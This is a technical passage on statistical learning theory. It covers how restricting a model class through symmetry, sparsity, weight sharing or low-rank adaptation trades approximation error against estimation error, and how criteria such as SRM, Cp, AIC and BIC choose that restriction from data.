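Comparing VC dimensions could not have proved this gain. A lower VC dimension gives a smaller upper bound on a model's error, but a smaller upper bound for one model does not show that the other does worse. As Elesedy and Zaidi note, a difference in VC dimension implies at most that the smaller class does better on some distribution. That distribution might be artificial, and on ordinary symmetric data the usual training methods might find nearly invariant models even without the restriction.

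In *Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Maass Martínez and Fontbona (2024) studied shallow networks in the limit of infinite width, trained on symmetric data with activations that respect the symmetry. Unrestricted training, training on randomly transformed examples, and training a network whose outputs are averaged over the group all follow exactly the same path. But their networks receive an endless stream of fresh examples. In linear regression, the gain from restricting the class comes from the noise in a finite training set, which is hardly ever symmetric even when the distribution is.

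For Rademacher complexity, Elesedy and Zaidi proved a more specific result. Let F be a class of functions, let F_S contain the group average of each function, and let F_A contain what remains after subtracting that average. If the input distribution respects the symmetry, then

0 ≤ Rad(F) − Rad(F_S) ≤ Rad(F_A)

Averaging never raises the complexity, and it lowers it by at most the complexity of the part it removes. If the functions in F are already nearly invariant, the reduction is small. The lower bound on the reduction is zero, so the result does not guarantee any.

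The upper limit on the saving can be close to the actual saving or far above it. For linear functions with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, d = 100 features of variance one, and N = 10,000, invariance under all reorderings of the features lowers the complexity from 0.100 to 0.008. This is a saving of 0.092, and the upper limit is 0.099. For invariance under one reflection, the upper limit is 0.008, but the saving is only 0.0005 because the length of a random vector in high dimensions barely changes when it loses one coordinate.

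### Choosing a few features out of many

A sparsity limit allows a linear classifier to use any s of p features. If we fixed the s features in advance, the VC dimension (without an intercept) would be s. When the data may determine the choice, Abramovich and Grinshtein (2017), in *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression*, show that it lies between

s·log2(2p/s) and 2s·log2(ep/s)

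The upper bound comes from counting labellings. There are at most (ep/s)^s ways to choose s of the p features, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma each choice gives at most (en/s)^s labellings of n points. Shattering the points requires all 2^n labellings, and the product of these two bounds is less than 2^n once n exceeds some constant multiple of s·log2(ep/s). *Pruning is Optimal for Learning Sparse Features in High-Dimensions* (2024) uses the same count and gives a bound of 6s·ln(ep/s) for sparse classifiers with an adjustable threshold.

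The case p = 8 and s = 1 illustrates the lower bound. Four points have 16 labellings, which form eight pairs of opposites. Suppose each of the eight features takes the values of one labelling from a different pair. Choosing a feature and the sign of its weight can then produce any labelling, so classifiers that use a single feature shatter the four points. For larger s, the same construction works on s separate blocks of features and points.

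With a million features and s = 10, the VC dimension is between 176 and 361, or 18 to 36 times what it would be with ten features fixed in advance. The capacity term grows with the square root of the VC dimension, so not knowing which features matter makes it four to six times larger. The sparsity limit still makes the term more than fifty times smaller than it would be with all million features.

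For noisy labels, the square root is the right rate. Abramovich and Grinshtein's selection method has an excess risk of order sqrt(s·ln(ep/s)/N), and for some sets of inputs no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The rate is faster if no input's label is close to a coin toss. Their method must search all subsets of features, about 3 × 10^53 in the example. They also show that Slope, a convex method that is practical for large problems, has the same rate under an extra condition on the inputs.

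Hieu and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, extended this kind of counting to deep networks. With L layers and K non-zero weights, their bound on the gap for the ramp loss is of order

sqrt(L·K/N)

up to logarithms and smaller terms. Earlier parameter-counting bounds had the total number of weights in place of K. Training may determine which weights are zero, because the proof applies a union bound over levels of sparsity. In the example network of the previous section (L = 11, about a million weights, N = 50,000), sqrt(L·K/N) is 15 with all the weights, 4.7 with a tenth of them and 1.5 with a hundredth. It falls below 1 only with fewer than about 4,500 weights, and that ignores the constants.

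The size of a bound depends heavily on which restriction it takes into account. For a 316 × 316 layer whose only non-zero weights lie on the diagonal, a bound based on sparsity scales with 316, while one based on rank scales with 99,856, the total number of weights. For a rank-one layer with no zero weights, the two figures are swapped.

Trained networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, so Hieu and Ledent also prove a version of their bound for approximate sparsity. It treats each layer as a few large weights plus many small ones, and depends on the number of large weights and a norm of the small ones. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with networks of three convolutional and five fully connected layers, using a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Their bound was much lower than one based on parameter count and rose more slowly as the layers grew wider. However, they left out the logarithmic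 factors and acknowledge that such bounds remain vacuous for large, deep networks.

### Weight sharing

Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem also covers models with several outputs, including a simple form of weight sharing. Suppose the input and the output each have d entries arranged in a ring, and shifting the input should shift the output by the same amount. A general linear map has d² weights, but a map that respects the shifts is a circular convolution, which has only d. Projecting onto the convolutions lowers the risk by σ²·(d² − d)/(N − d − 1). With d = 100 and N = 200, the total estimation error over the 100 outputs falls from 101σ² to 1.01σ².

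Known upper bounds on the VC dimension of deep convolutional networks fall as weight sharing removes parameters. *On the VC dimension of deep group convolutional neural networks* (2024) gives a bound for networks built on general symmetries, which depends on the number of parameters and layers in much the same way as earlier bounds for ordinary convolutional networks. Such bounds do not prove that fully connected networks need more data. A wide enough fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional one can, so an algorithm could train it as if it were convolutional. Any proof that fully connected networks need more data therefore has to take the training algorithm into account.

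*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) considers a fully connected network trained by stochastic gradient descent from Gaussian initial weights. If all the training and test inputs are rotated in the same way and the network is trained again, its predictions have the same distribution as before. Learning one function is therefore as hard for this algorithm as learning every rotated version of that function.

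In the simplest example, each d-dimensional input has a single non-zero entry, +1 or −1, whose sign is the label. A method that ignores rotations can use only the angles between inputs. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of new inputs are at right angles to everything in the training set. The method does no better than chance on those inputs, so it is wrong at least a quarter of the time overall.

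In one regression task, the inputs are d independent Gaussian features and the label is a weighted sum of their squares, with unknown weights. A suitable convolutional network has only d weights to find, but rotations turn such sums into general quadratic functions, which have d(d + 1)/2 coefficients. Li and colleagues prove that any method whose predictions stay the same when the training and test inputs are rotated together needs at least (1 − ε)·d(d + 3)/2 − 1 examples to bring the squared error down to a share ε of the average squared label. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 4,634 examples, while the convolutional network needs at most 100.

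They also give a classification task with Gaussian inputs, in which the label shows whether the first half of the input has a larger sum of squares than the second. Fully connected networks need on the order of d² examples, while the number a two-layer convolutional network needs does not depend on d. A VC argument would give a weaker result, because it would show only that each training method does badly on some distribution, which could differ from method to method. Rotation does not change the Gaussian distribution, so this single task is hard for all of these methods.

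Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, can perform differently when the inputs are rotated, but not when the pixels are reordered. For methods unaffected by reordering, Li and colleagues use the task of telling whether two lit pixels in a ring of d pixels are adjacent or separated by one pixel. These methods need at least d/10 examples to get the error down to a quarter, or 100 for a thousand pixels. With seven examples, ERM over a small convolutional class makes no errors with 95% probability.

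A convolutional network shares weights and is also local, meaning that each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) separated these two effects in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*. Their images have k patches of d pixels each. One randomly chosen patch contains a fixed signal whose sign is the label, and Gaussian noise is added to every patch. They compared fully connected networks with convolutional networks and locally connected networks, which have separate weights for each patch. The figures below leave out constants, logarithms and the noise level.

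| Network | Weights | Examples needed | With k = 10, d = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | k²d | At least k²d | At least 10,000 |
| Locally connected | kd | Between kd and k(k + d) | 1,000 to 1,100 |
| Convolutional | d | At most k + d | At most 110 |

A fully connected network has to locate the patches and then learn the signal separately in each one, and each task increases the number of examples needed by a factor of k. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, as a bound in terms of C/N predicts. These results fit both sqrt(C/N) and C/N, because both stay constant when N grows in proportion to C.

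Weight sharing does not help on every local task. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) proves similar guarantees for locally connected and convolutional networks when the label depends on a short pattern of consecutive bits.

The gain from sharing also depends on the inputs. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, analysed one-hidden-layer networks that learn from a convolutional "teacher" network and see each example only once. If input positions are uncorrelated, the convolutional network learns faster than the locally connected one by a factor of exactly the number of positions, which is also the ratio of their parameter counts. Locality gives a smaller gain. With D features at each position, a network with filters of the right size needs on the order of D examples, while one with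 larger filters needs on the order of D·log D.

Neighbouring positions in real images are strongly correlated, which weakens the advantage of weight sharing. A convolutional network has the same filter error at every position, so with correlated inputs its errors add up, while the errors of a locally connected network's separate filters partly cancel. The convolutional network's final error is about 3.2 times that of the locally connected one with noisy labels, six positions, a correlation of 0.5, teacher weights of unit size and the same small learning rate for both. When Mori and Weber instead chose the best learning rate for each network and training length, the locally connected network did better in short runs and the convolutional one in long runs.

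## When does the added bias outweigh the gain?

Most of the gains calculated so far came from restrictions that the true function satisfies. If the best function in H lies outside H', the restriction raises the approximation error, so it helps only if it reduces the estimation error by more.

### The break-even condition

Let a be the added approximation error, meaning the risk of the best function in H' minus the risk of the best function in H. Let E(N) and E'(N) be the average estimation errors of ERM over H and H' with N examples. The restricted class gives the lower expected risk exactly when

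a < E(N) − E'(N)

The left side does not depend on N, while the right side is at most E(N), which tends to zero if uniform convergence holds. So a restriction with a > 0 hurts once N passes a crossing point, N*.

If a = 0, more data can shrink the advantage of the restriction, but this argument gives no N*. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) includes an example in which the label does not depend on the order of the inputs. With eight inputs and 1,000 training examples, a network that ignores the order reached 97.9% accuracy and an unrestricted network reached 85.8%. With 100,000 examples, they reached 99.5% and 96.8%.

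### What the bounds predict for N*

Suppose the estimation errors are c·sqrt(C/N) and c·sqrt(C'/N) for some constant c. Then

N* = c²·(sqrt(C) − sqrt(C'))²/a²

With C = 50, C' = 10, a = 0.1 and c = 1, N* is about 1,530, and halving a quadruples N*. If the estimation errors are instead c·C/N and c·C'/N, as for least squares on large samples, N* is c·(C − C')/a = 400, and halving a only doubles it.

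N* depends heavily on the constant c. The ghost-sample bound on the gap has a factor of 8/N under the square root, and the estimation error can be twice the gap bound, so c² is at least 32. This raises N* from 1,530 to about 49,000, even before including the logarithm.

These values of N* mark where two upper bounds cross, and the risks themselves may cross elsewhere. If both bounds overstate the estimation error tenfold, the true N* is a hundred times smaller. If the bound for H is much looser than the bound for H', the restriction can appear to remove error that H never had. As with the VC dimensions in the previous section, comparing two upper bounds cannot prove which class does better. A proof would need a lower bound on the risk for H on the same distribution.

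### An exact case: leaving out features

We can calculate both risks for least squares in the linear-regression setting of the previous section, with independent Gaussian features of variance one. The restricted model uses only k of the d features, and b² is the sum of the squared true weights of the omitted features.

The full fit's excess risk (risk above the noise level σ²) is again σ²d/(N − d − 1). For the restricted model, the omitted features act as extra noise of variance b², independent of the features it uses. Its excess risk is therefore

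b² + (σ² + b²)·k/(N − k − 1)

The omitted signal raises the risk twice, once as bias and once as noise that makes the remaining weights harder to estimate. Setting the two excess risks equal gives a single solution with N above d + 1:

N* = d + 1 + (d − k)·σ²/b²

With d = 50, k = 10, σ² = 1 and b² = 0.1, N* is 451, and both excess risks are 0.125 there.

| N | Excess risk, all 50 features | Excess risk, 10 features | Generalisation gap, all 50 | Generalisation gap, 10 |
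| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.020 | 0.224 | 1.520 | 0.234 |
| 200 | 0.336 | 0.158 | 0.586 | 0.113 |
| 451 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.236 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.103 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.101 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

The restricted model has a smaller generalisation gap than the full model in every row, even where its risk is far higher. At N = 10,000, its gap is about a fifth of the full model's, but its excess risk is twenty times as large. The gap alone therefore doesn't show when the restriction starts to increase risk.

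The formula for N* also has a simple reading. Leaving out the features pays when

b²/(d − k) < σ²/(N − d − 1)

The left side is the average squared weight of an omitted feature, and the right side is the average squared error with which the full fit estimates each weight. Dropping features is therefore better when their weights are smaller than the error in estimating them, even though those weights are not zero. In the example, a typical omitted weight is 0.05, and the full fit's typical error falls to that level at N = 451. With b² = 0.01, N* rises to 4,051.

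In 1968, the econometricians Toro-Vizcarrondo and Wallace proposed a test of whether a restriction in linear regression lowers the mean squared error. Omitting a single feature lowers it when the square of the feature's true weight is smaller than the variance of its estimated weight. Their test uses the same statistic as the standard test that the weight is zero, but rejects the restriction only at a larger value, because a slightly false restriction can still lower the error.

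When Gaussian features are correlated, the formulas still hold if b² counts only the part of the omitted signal that the remaining features cannot predict, so dropping one of two nearly identical features adds little error. But one has to refit the model afterwards. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, proved that imposing a correct symmetry on a finished fit can be worse than leaving the fit alone. The paper's formulas show this for two features with a correlation of 0.99, of which only the first affects the label. The excess risk is 2σ²/(N − 3) for the full fit and σ²/(N − 2) for a fit on the first feature alone. Fitting both and then deleting the second weight gives about 50σ²/(N − 3), because the data determine the sum of the two weights well but only loosely determine how it divides between them.

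### The error that a wrong symmetry forces

A symmetry that the true function lacks adds approximation error in the same way. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculated the lowest error that any model with a given symmetry can reach, however flexible it is otherwise. An input and all its transformed copies form an orbit, and an invariant classifier has to give every input in an orbit the same label. Its best choice is the most probable label in the orbit, and the total probability of the other labels is the error it can't avoid. If an orbit contains two inputs with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 and different labels, that orbit adds at least 0.3 to the error.

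For squared loss, the best constant on an orbit is the true function's average over that orbit, so the forced error is the function's variance within orbits, averaged over all orbits. The omitted-feature example is a special case. Requiring a linear model to ignore sign changes in each omitted feature removes those features, and the average variance within orbits is b².

Wang and colleagues tested the classification formula on printed digits, using a network whose output does not change when the image is reflected or rotated by quarter turns. A half turn makes a 6 look like a 9, so the network should get only half of these two digits right. Together they make up a fifth of the data, so the forced error is 10%. The network reached 92.5% accuracy, slightly above the predicted limit of 90%, probably because a rotated 9 differs a little from a 6 in some fonts. An ordinary convolutional network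 reached 96.6%.

Imposing a symmetry can hurt even when the forced error is zero. In a robot task, the correct action was to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The left and right sides of the workspace had different shades of grey, so no scene in the data was the mirror image of another. A network with mirror symmetry could therefore have solved the task, but it had to learn which shades belonged to which side. It succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

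The four-point example in the same paper shows how poorly a saving in capacity can compare with its cost. The points lie at the corners of a square, opposite corners have the same label, and the sign of a third coordinate gives the label. A linear classifier can use the third coordinate and make no errors. If it has to ignore that coordinate's sign, only the square remains, and it gets at most three points right. The lowest possible error rises from 0 to 1/4, while the Rademacher complexity on these points falls only from 1 to 15/16. (Wang and colleagues give 31/32, which counts the share of correct signs in the two hard cases instead of the correlation.)

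### How much symmetry to impose

A model can also respect only some of the transformations in a group. Petrache and Trivedi bounded the sum of the worst generalisation gap and the approximation error for such models. Let λ be the share of the transformations that the model respects exactly. For a finite group and a large enough sample, the part of their bound that depends on λ has the form

A·λ^(2/D) + B/sqrt(N·λ)

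where A and B are constants and D is the dimension of the group, about 1 for rotations of a flat image. The first term bounds the approximation error and grows with the amount of symmetry. The second comes from the gap and shrinks. Their sum has a single minimum, and setting the derivative to zero puts it at a value of λ proportional to N^(−D/(D+4)). For D = 1, the best share of symmetry halves when the sample grows by a factor of 32.

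The best restriction weakens as data accumulate, which agrees with the break-even condition. But we cannot use the formula to work out how much symmetry a particular task needs. Its first term depends on how quickly the true function can vary, not on whether the function has the symmetry. It therefore penalises a large λ even when the true function is perfectly symmetric and full symmetry would add no approximation error. Petrache and Trivedi do not expect the optimum to be sharp at this level of generality.

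### The cost of a correct symmetry in a small model

Even a correct symmetry can add approximation error if the model is also limited in size. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their example is the function max(|a|, |b|, |a − b|), which does not change when a and b swap places or when both change sign. An unrestricted network can compute it with three hidden units:

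ReLU(a) + ReLU(−b) + ReLU(b − a)

Designers usually build symmetric networks by making every layer respect the symmetry. Such a network needs a matching unit for each sign change, so it takes six units to compute the same function. With a single unit, the only function with this symmetry that it can compute is zero.

Making the network wider can remove this loss. Chen and colleagues proved that a network with symmetry in every layer needs at most twice as many units to compute any invariant function that an unrestricted network can compute. If no unrestricted network of the original size fits the target exactly, multiplying the width by the number of transformations is enough to match the error of the best one, provided the data distribution is symmetric. The wider network can still be more restricted. In their example, the six symmetric units share five adjustable parameters, while the three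 unrestricted units have nine.

Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, found exactly how much a symmetry restriction raises the loss in a related case. An attention head in a transformer compares two tokens through an inner product of k numbers. Suppose it has to learn a similarity between directions in space that does not change when both directions rotate together. The components of such a similarity come in groups of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and rotations mix the components within each group. A symmetric head therefore has to use all of a group or none of it, whereas an unrestricted head uses the k strongest components. If U is the signal that the unrestricted head captures and I is the signal in the best whole groups that fit within k components, the symmetry raises the log loss by (U − I)/(2σ²).

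In Chlon and Chlon's example with k = 6, U is 3.64 and I is 2.92, because the symmetric head fills only four of its six places. The added bias is 0.36/σ², and no amount of data removes it. With k = 4 or k = 9, whole groups fit exactly and there is no added bias. Heads they trained with squared error broke the symmetry at exactly the predicted sizes. With the softmax that real attention uses, the results matched the prediction less closely. When attention focused on few tokens, asymmetric heads beat every head built from whole groups at 16 of 20 sizes.

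### Experiments with imperfect symmetries

Researchers can look for the break-even point in simulations by gradually breaking a symmetry. *Certified World Models* (2026) describes a particle moving in a bowl that becomes less and less round. The experiment compares a rotation-symmetric model with an ordinary one, both trained on a narrow range of orientations and tested on the full circle. In the round bowl, the symmetric model's error outside the training range was 68 to 320 times lower. The symmetric model stayed ahead until the measured asymmetry reached about 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the random seed, and then fell behind.

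Such results depend on the test data. Hongbo Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, found that a symmetric model kept its advantage on unseen orientations even when more than half of the symmetry was broken. On orientations like those in the training data, it had no advantage even with perfect symmetry. The condition a < E(N) − E'(N) applies only to the second case, because it assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution.

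*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) compared a correct symmetry with a wrong one of the same size. The inputs were points in a ring, and the label alternated around it. With twelve-fold symmetry, a network that averaged over the correct rotations needed 400 examples to reach 80% accuracy (1,600 in a rerun), and an ordinary network needed 6,400. Networks that averaged over rotations by the wrong angle did clearly worse than those with the correct symmetry. Adly also states in the abstract that the wrong symmetry was worse than none, but the 95% interval for that comparison, −1.93 to 1.48, includes zero, so the experiment does not settle it.

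In real data, the labels may have a symmetry that the inputs lack. ModelNet40 is a collection of three-dimensional shapes in 40 classes. A chair is still a chair when turned over, but the standard version of the data shows most objects upright. Lawrence and colleagues measured an accuracy of 60.1% for a rotation-symmetric network and 78.1% for an ordinary network trained without rotated copies. Molecules in the QM7b data set also come in preferred orientations, yet there the symmetric network's error in predicting a molecule's dipole moment was less than half the ordinary network's (41 against 100). The results may differ because orientation is more useful for predicting the label in one data set than in the other. A classifier given only the orientation reached 12.5% accuracy on ModelNet40, against 8.9% after random rotation, while orientation was almost no help in predicting the dipole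 moments.

Some of the performance lost by imposing symmetry comes from training rather than from restricting the model class. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, gave symmetric networks an extra input that breaks the symmetry. They either kept this input or faded it out during training. Fading it out leaves a strictly symmetric network. For ModelNet40, the column for permanently broken symmetry is for an existing network that receives orientation information.

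| Task | Strict symmetry | Broken permanently | Broken only during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting smoke plumes (error, lower is better) | 81.2 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet photographs (accuracy, %) | 70.6 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| ModelNet40, upright shapes (accuracy, %) | 83.7 | 88.0 | 84.6 |
| ModelNet40, randomly rotated shapes (accuracy, %) | 83.6 | 14.8 | 84.6 |

On ImageNet, the final network in the last column belongs to the same strictly symmetric class as the first, yet it recovers 0.5 of the 0.8 points, so more than half of the apparent bias was optimisation error. On upright ModelNet40 shapes, most of the difference remained, as expected if orientation carries real information. The smoke and ImageNet differences are small and rest on two or three training runs each. The last row shows the risk of dropping a symmetry because it lowers accuracy on the available test set.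 The model that did better on that test set was almost useless once the shapes were rotated.

### Low-rank fine-tuning of language models

Developers face the same choice when they fine-tune a language model, which means training it further for a particular task. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, so the change has rank at most r. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, r = 16 leaves 131,072 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

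*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) quotes an upper bound of order sqrt(r·d/N) for one variant of LoRA, where d is the width of the matrix. Reducing the rank r from 4,096 to 16 would shrink that bound by a factor of 16. Whether accuracy improves depends on how well a low-rank matrix can approximate the weight change the task requires.

For some tasks, the added bias clearly outweighs the gain. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues that compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, using Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights. LoRA with rank 16 or 64 did worse than full fine-tuning both in continued pretraining, which uses very large amounts of text, and in instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and answers. Rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. Capturing 90%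 of the variance in the weight changes from full fine-tuning took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

On smaller data sets, the restriction often causes no measurable loss in performance. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, reports experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems. In longer runs, the low ranks fell behind, and the higher the rank, the later this happened, as if the adapter had run out of capacity. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for every setting. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so a comparison at one shared rate would have put at least one of the methods at a disadvantage.

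In reinforcement learning, where the only feedback was whether an answer was correct, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines explains this with a rough calculation. Training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so if each attempt provides one bit of information, training provides about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the eight-billion-weight Llama model has three million adjustable numbers.

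Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other firms, fine-tuned on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 30,000 examples. Higher ranks matched full fine-tuning at every size, while ranks 1 and 4 began to trail it at 30,000. This resembles the approach to an N*, except that the low ranks had no clear lead on the smaller samples. The lead may be missing because the pretrained model and short training already limit overfitting, leaving little estimation error for the rank limit to remove.

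The number of adjustable weights does not determine how much a restriction hurts performance either. Thinking Machines compared two LoRA adapters of about 250 million weights each. The one that changed only the attention layers, with rank 256, did clearly worse than the one that changed only the feed-forward layers, with rank 128. LoRA's performance also dropped more than full fine-tuning's when each training step used many examples, and a higher rank did not help. The extra drop probably comes from optimising a product of two matrices rather than from approximation error.

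There is less evidence that a lower rank improves accuracy on the task itself. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Jang and colleagues with Phi3, a small language model, and 15,000 examples. Raising the rank from 16 to 32 lowered the average accuracy on eight commonsense tasks from 81.8% to 80.3%. Estimation error could explain this drop, but with only one comparison, so could chance or a poorly chosen learning rate. In a study of image models, *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), LoRA and full fine-tuning performed about equally well on average, and LoRA's results varied about half as much between random seeds. The estimate of that variation is very uncertain because the study used only three seeds per setting.

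The clearer benefit is in preserving what the model could already do. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, on HackerNoon) reports that LoRA maintained performance outside the new task better than standard methods such as weight decay. For a developer who needs those older abilities, the relevant risk includes error on the older tasks, so a restriction may lower that risk even if it reduces accuracy on the new task. But much of this advantage came from learning less. In general, adapters that learned more forgot about as much as full fine-tuning did. LoRA learned a comparable amount while forgetting less only in some of the coding experiments.

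## How is the right amount of restriction chosen from data?

The break-even condition compares an added approximation error with a reduction in estimation error. Both depend on the unknown distribution P, so nobody can calculate N* in advance. Minimising training error alone would always favour the largest class, because training error never rises when the class grows. Practitioners therefore either add a penalty for capacity to the training error or measure each candidate's error on examples kept out of training.

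### Structural risk minimisation

Vapnik's method, structural risk minimisation (SRM), starts from a sequence of classes H_1, H_2, H_3 and so on, each contained in the next, such as polynomials of increasing degree. The user has to fix this sequence before seeing the data. Let f_k be the function that ERM picks from H_k, g_k the function in H_k with the lowest risk, and d_k the VC dimension of H_k.

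The method needs a bound that holds for all the classes at once. As with the nested norm balls, we let the bound for class k fail with probability delta/(k·(k+1)). The ghost-sample bound then gives the penalty

pen(k) = sqrt((8/N) · (d_k·ln(2eN/d_k) + ln(4k(k+1)/delta)))

SRM runs ERM in every class and returns the f_k with the lowest sum R_emp(f_k) + pen(k). Call the winner f_s. With probability at least 1 − delta, the following holds for every k:

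R(f_s) ≤ R_emp(f_s) + pen(s) ≤ R_emp(f_k) + pen(k) ≤ R_emp(g_k) + pen(k) ≤ R(g_k) + 2·pen(k)

This is the earlier argument for ERM with one new step, the second, which holds because f_s has the lowest sum. Since k was arbitrary,

R(f_s) ≤ min over k of [R(g_k) + 2·pen(k)]

Statisticians call this guarantee an oracle inequality. Someone who knew the lowest risk in every class could pick the class with the smallest sum of that risk and twice the penalty. Structural risk minimization (SRM) gets the same guarantee without knowing any of those risks.

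Searching over the classes increases the penalty only slightly. With d_k = 10, N = 10,000 and delta = 0.05, the penalty is 0.269 for a single class chosen in advance, 0.276 for the tenth class on the list and 0.289 for the thousandth.

Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi showed in *Model Selection and Error Estimation* that SRM works with any reliable upper estimate of the risk of each f_k. The factor of 2 also disappears in expectation, because the expected training error of g_k is R(g_k). Their inequality adds a term of about sqrt(ln k/m) for the search, where m measures how reliable the estimates are.

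An oracle inequality is less useful, though, when its penalty is much larger than the true gap between training and test error. Suppose N = 10,000 and the list has two classes, with VC dimensions of 10 and 100. Their penalties are 0.27 and 0.71, so SRM selects the larger class only if it lowers the training error by more than 0.44. If the smaller class has a training error of 0.20, the larger class can lower it by at most 0.20, so SRM selects the smaller class even if the larger one has a training error of 0.05 and a true gap of 0.01.

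### Penalties that depend on the data

The VC penalty is nearly the best possible in the worst case over distributions. Koltchinskii's *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* shows that a method given only how fast the approximation error shrinks along the list cannot improve on the penalty's rate by more than a logarithmic factor. On a particular distribution, however, the penalty is often far too large, and SRM then chooses too small a class.

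Koltchinskii's alternative is to compute a Rademacher penalty for each class by running ERM on coin-toss labels, as before, and then once more on the opposite labels. The second run is needed because this penalty takes the absolute value of the correlation. Let G_k be the largest distance between risk and training error in H_k, averaged over samples from P. With high probability, the selected function has a risk of at most

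min over k of [R(g_k) + 5·G_k + (6t_k + 2)/sqrt(N)]

where t_k grows slowly along the list to pay for the search. This is a real improvement in kind, because G_k belongs to the actual distribution and not to the worst one. The constants are still large. For the tenth class, with N = 10,000 and delta = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.23.

Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi proposed an even simpler penalty, the maximal discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's error on the first half of the sample and its error on the second half. It can be computed by flipping the labels in the first half and running ERM once, and it equals one minus twice the resulting training error. If the algorithm can reach only part of the class, the guarantee still holds as long as the algorithm minimises training error over that part on both the original and the flipped labels.

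Penalties like these are of order sqrt(C/N), which is too large when the estimation error falls like C/N. For nested classes whose penalties grow with the size of the class, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin describe an oracle inequality that allows the faster rates. The constants are a problem here too, but *Rejoinder* (2007), a reply to comments on a lecture about such inequalities, predicts that they will not "forever remain prohibitively large".

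### Counting parameters: Cp, AIC and BIC

Long before this, statisticians had penalties of order C/N for models with k adjustable parameters. Mallows' Cp is the easiest to derive. In least squares with k weights, noise of variance σ² and a squared bias of B at the training inputs, the average training error is σ² + B − σ²k/N, because fitting absorbs part of the noise. On fresh labels at the same inputs, the average error is σ² + B + σ²k/N. Cp adds the difference, 2σ²k/N, to the training error (up to rescaling).

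The same calculation shows that if the penalty is too small, the criterion selects one of the largest models available. With a penalty of c·k/N, the average total is σ² + B + (c − σ²)·k/N, which keeps falling as weights are added if c is below σ². So the right penalty is twice the smallest one that prevents this. *Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics* (2019) surveys methods based on this fact. They raise c until the selected size suddenly drops and then double it, so they do not require the value of σ².

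The Akaike information criterion (AIC) extends the idea to any model with a likelihood, meaning the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a heavier penalty. *What is in the model?* (2025) gives the standard formulas, in which ℓ is the logarithm of the likelihood and the lowest value wins:

AIC = −2ℓ + 2k

BIC = −2ℓ + k·ln N

For Gaussian noise of known variance, AIC ranks models exactly as Cp does. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) explains that BIC comes instead from the probability of the data under a model, averaged over the parameter values that a prior allows. If the true model is among the candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches one as N grows. AIC lacks this property because it adds a single useless feature to a linear model about 16% of the time, however large N is. BIC does so 0.24% of the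 time at N = 10,000.

That advantage can become a disadvantage when small effects are real. In the earlier example with 50 features, 40 of them weak, the full fit has the lower risk once N passes 451. If σ² is known, average AIC starts to favour the full fit near that point, at N = 410, but average BIC does so only at about 2,800. At N = 1,000, BIC would therefore usually keep the ten-feature model, whose excess risk is about twice that of the full fit. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) distinguishes the two criteria by their assumptions: BIC is for finding a true model among the candidates, and AIC is for predicting well when every candidate is an approximation.

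Both criteria assume that the parameter count measures capacity. Their penalties do not change when a norm limit shrinks the class, and in their basic form they add no penalty for searching through many possible features. With 1,000 useless, uncorrelated features and N = 10,000, BIC would select about 2.4 of them on average. *The Pivotal Information Criterion* (2026) reports that BIC is known to select too many variables and proposes a stricter penalty. The effect on prediction can be small. On a prostate cancer data set, the relative test error was 0.454 for BIC and ranged from 0.435 to 0.483 for three versions of the new criterion.

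*Theory as data compression* (2026) compared selection criteria in behavioural economics by fitting models of risky choice to each person's decisions separately. AIC and cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out data) most often selected the richest model, and BIC usually selected one of intermediate size. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which selects the model that gives the shortest total description of the model and the data, most often selected a model with one parameter. MDL's penalty also differed between models with the same number of parameters. Nobody knows the true model of these people's choices, so the comparison can't show which criterion is right.

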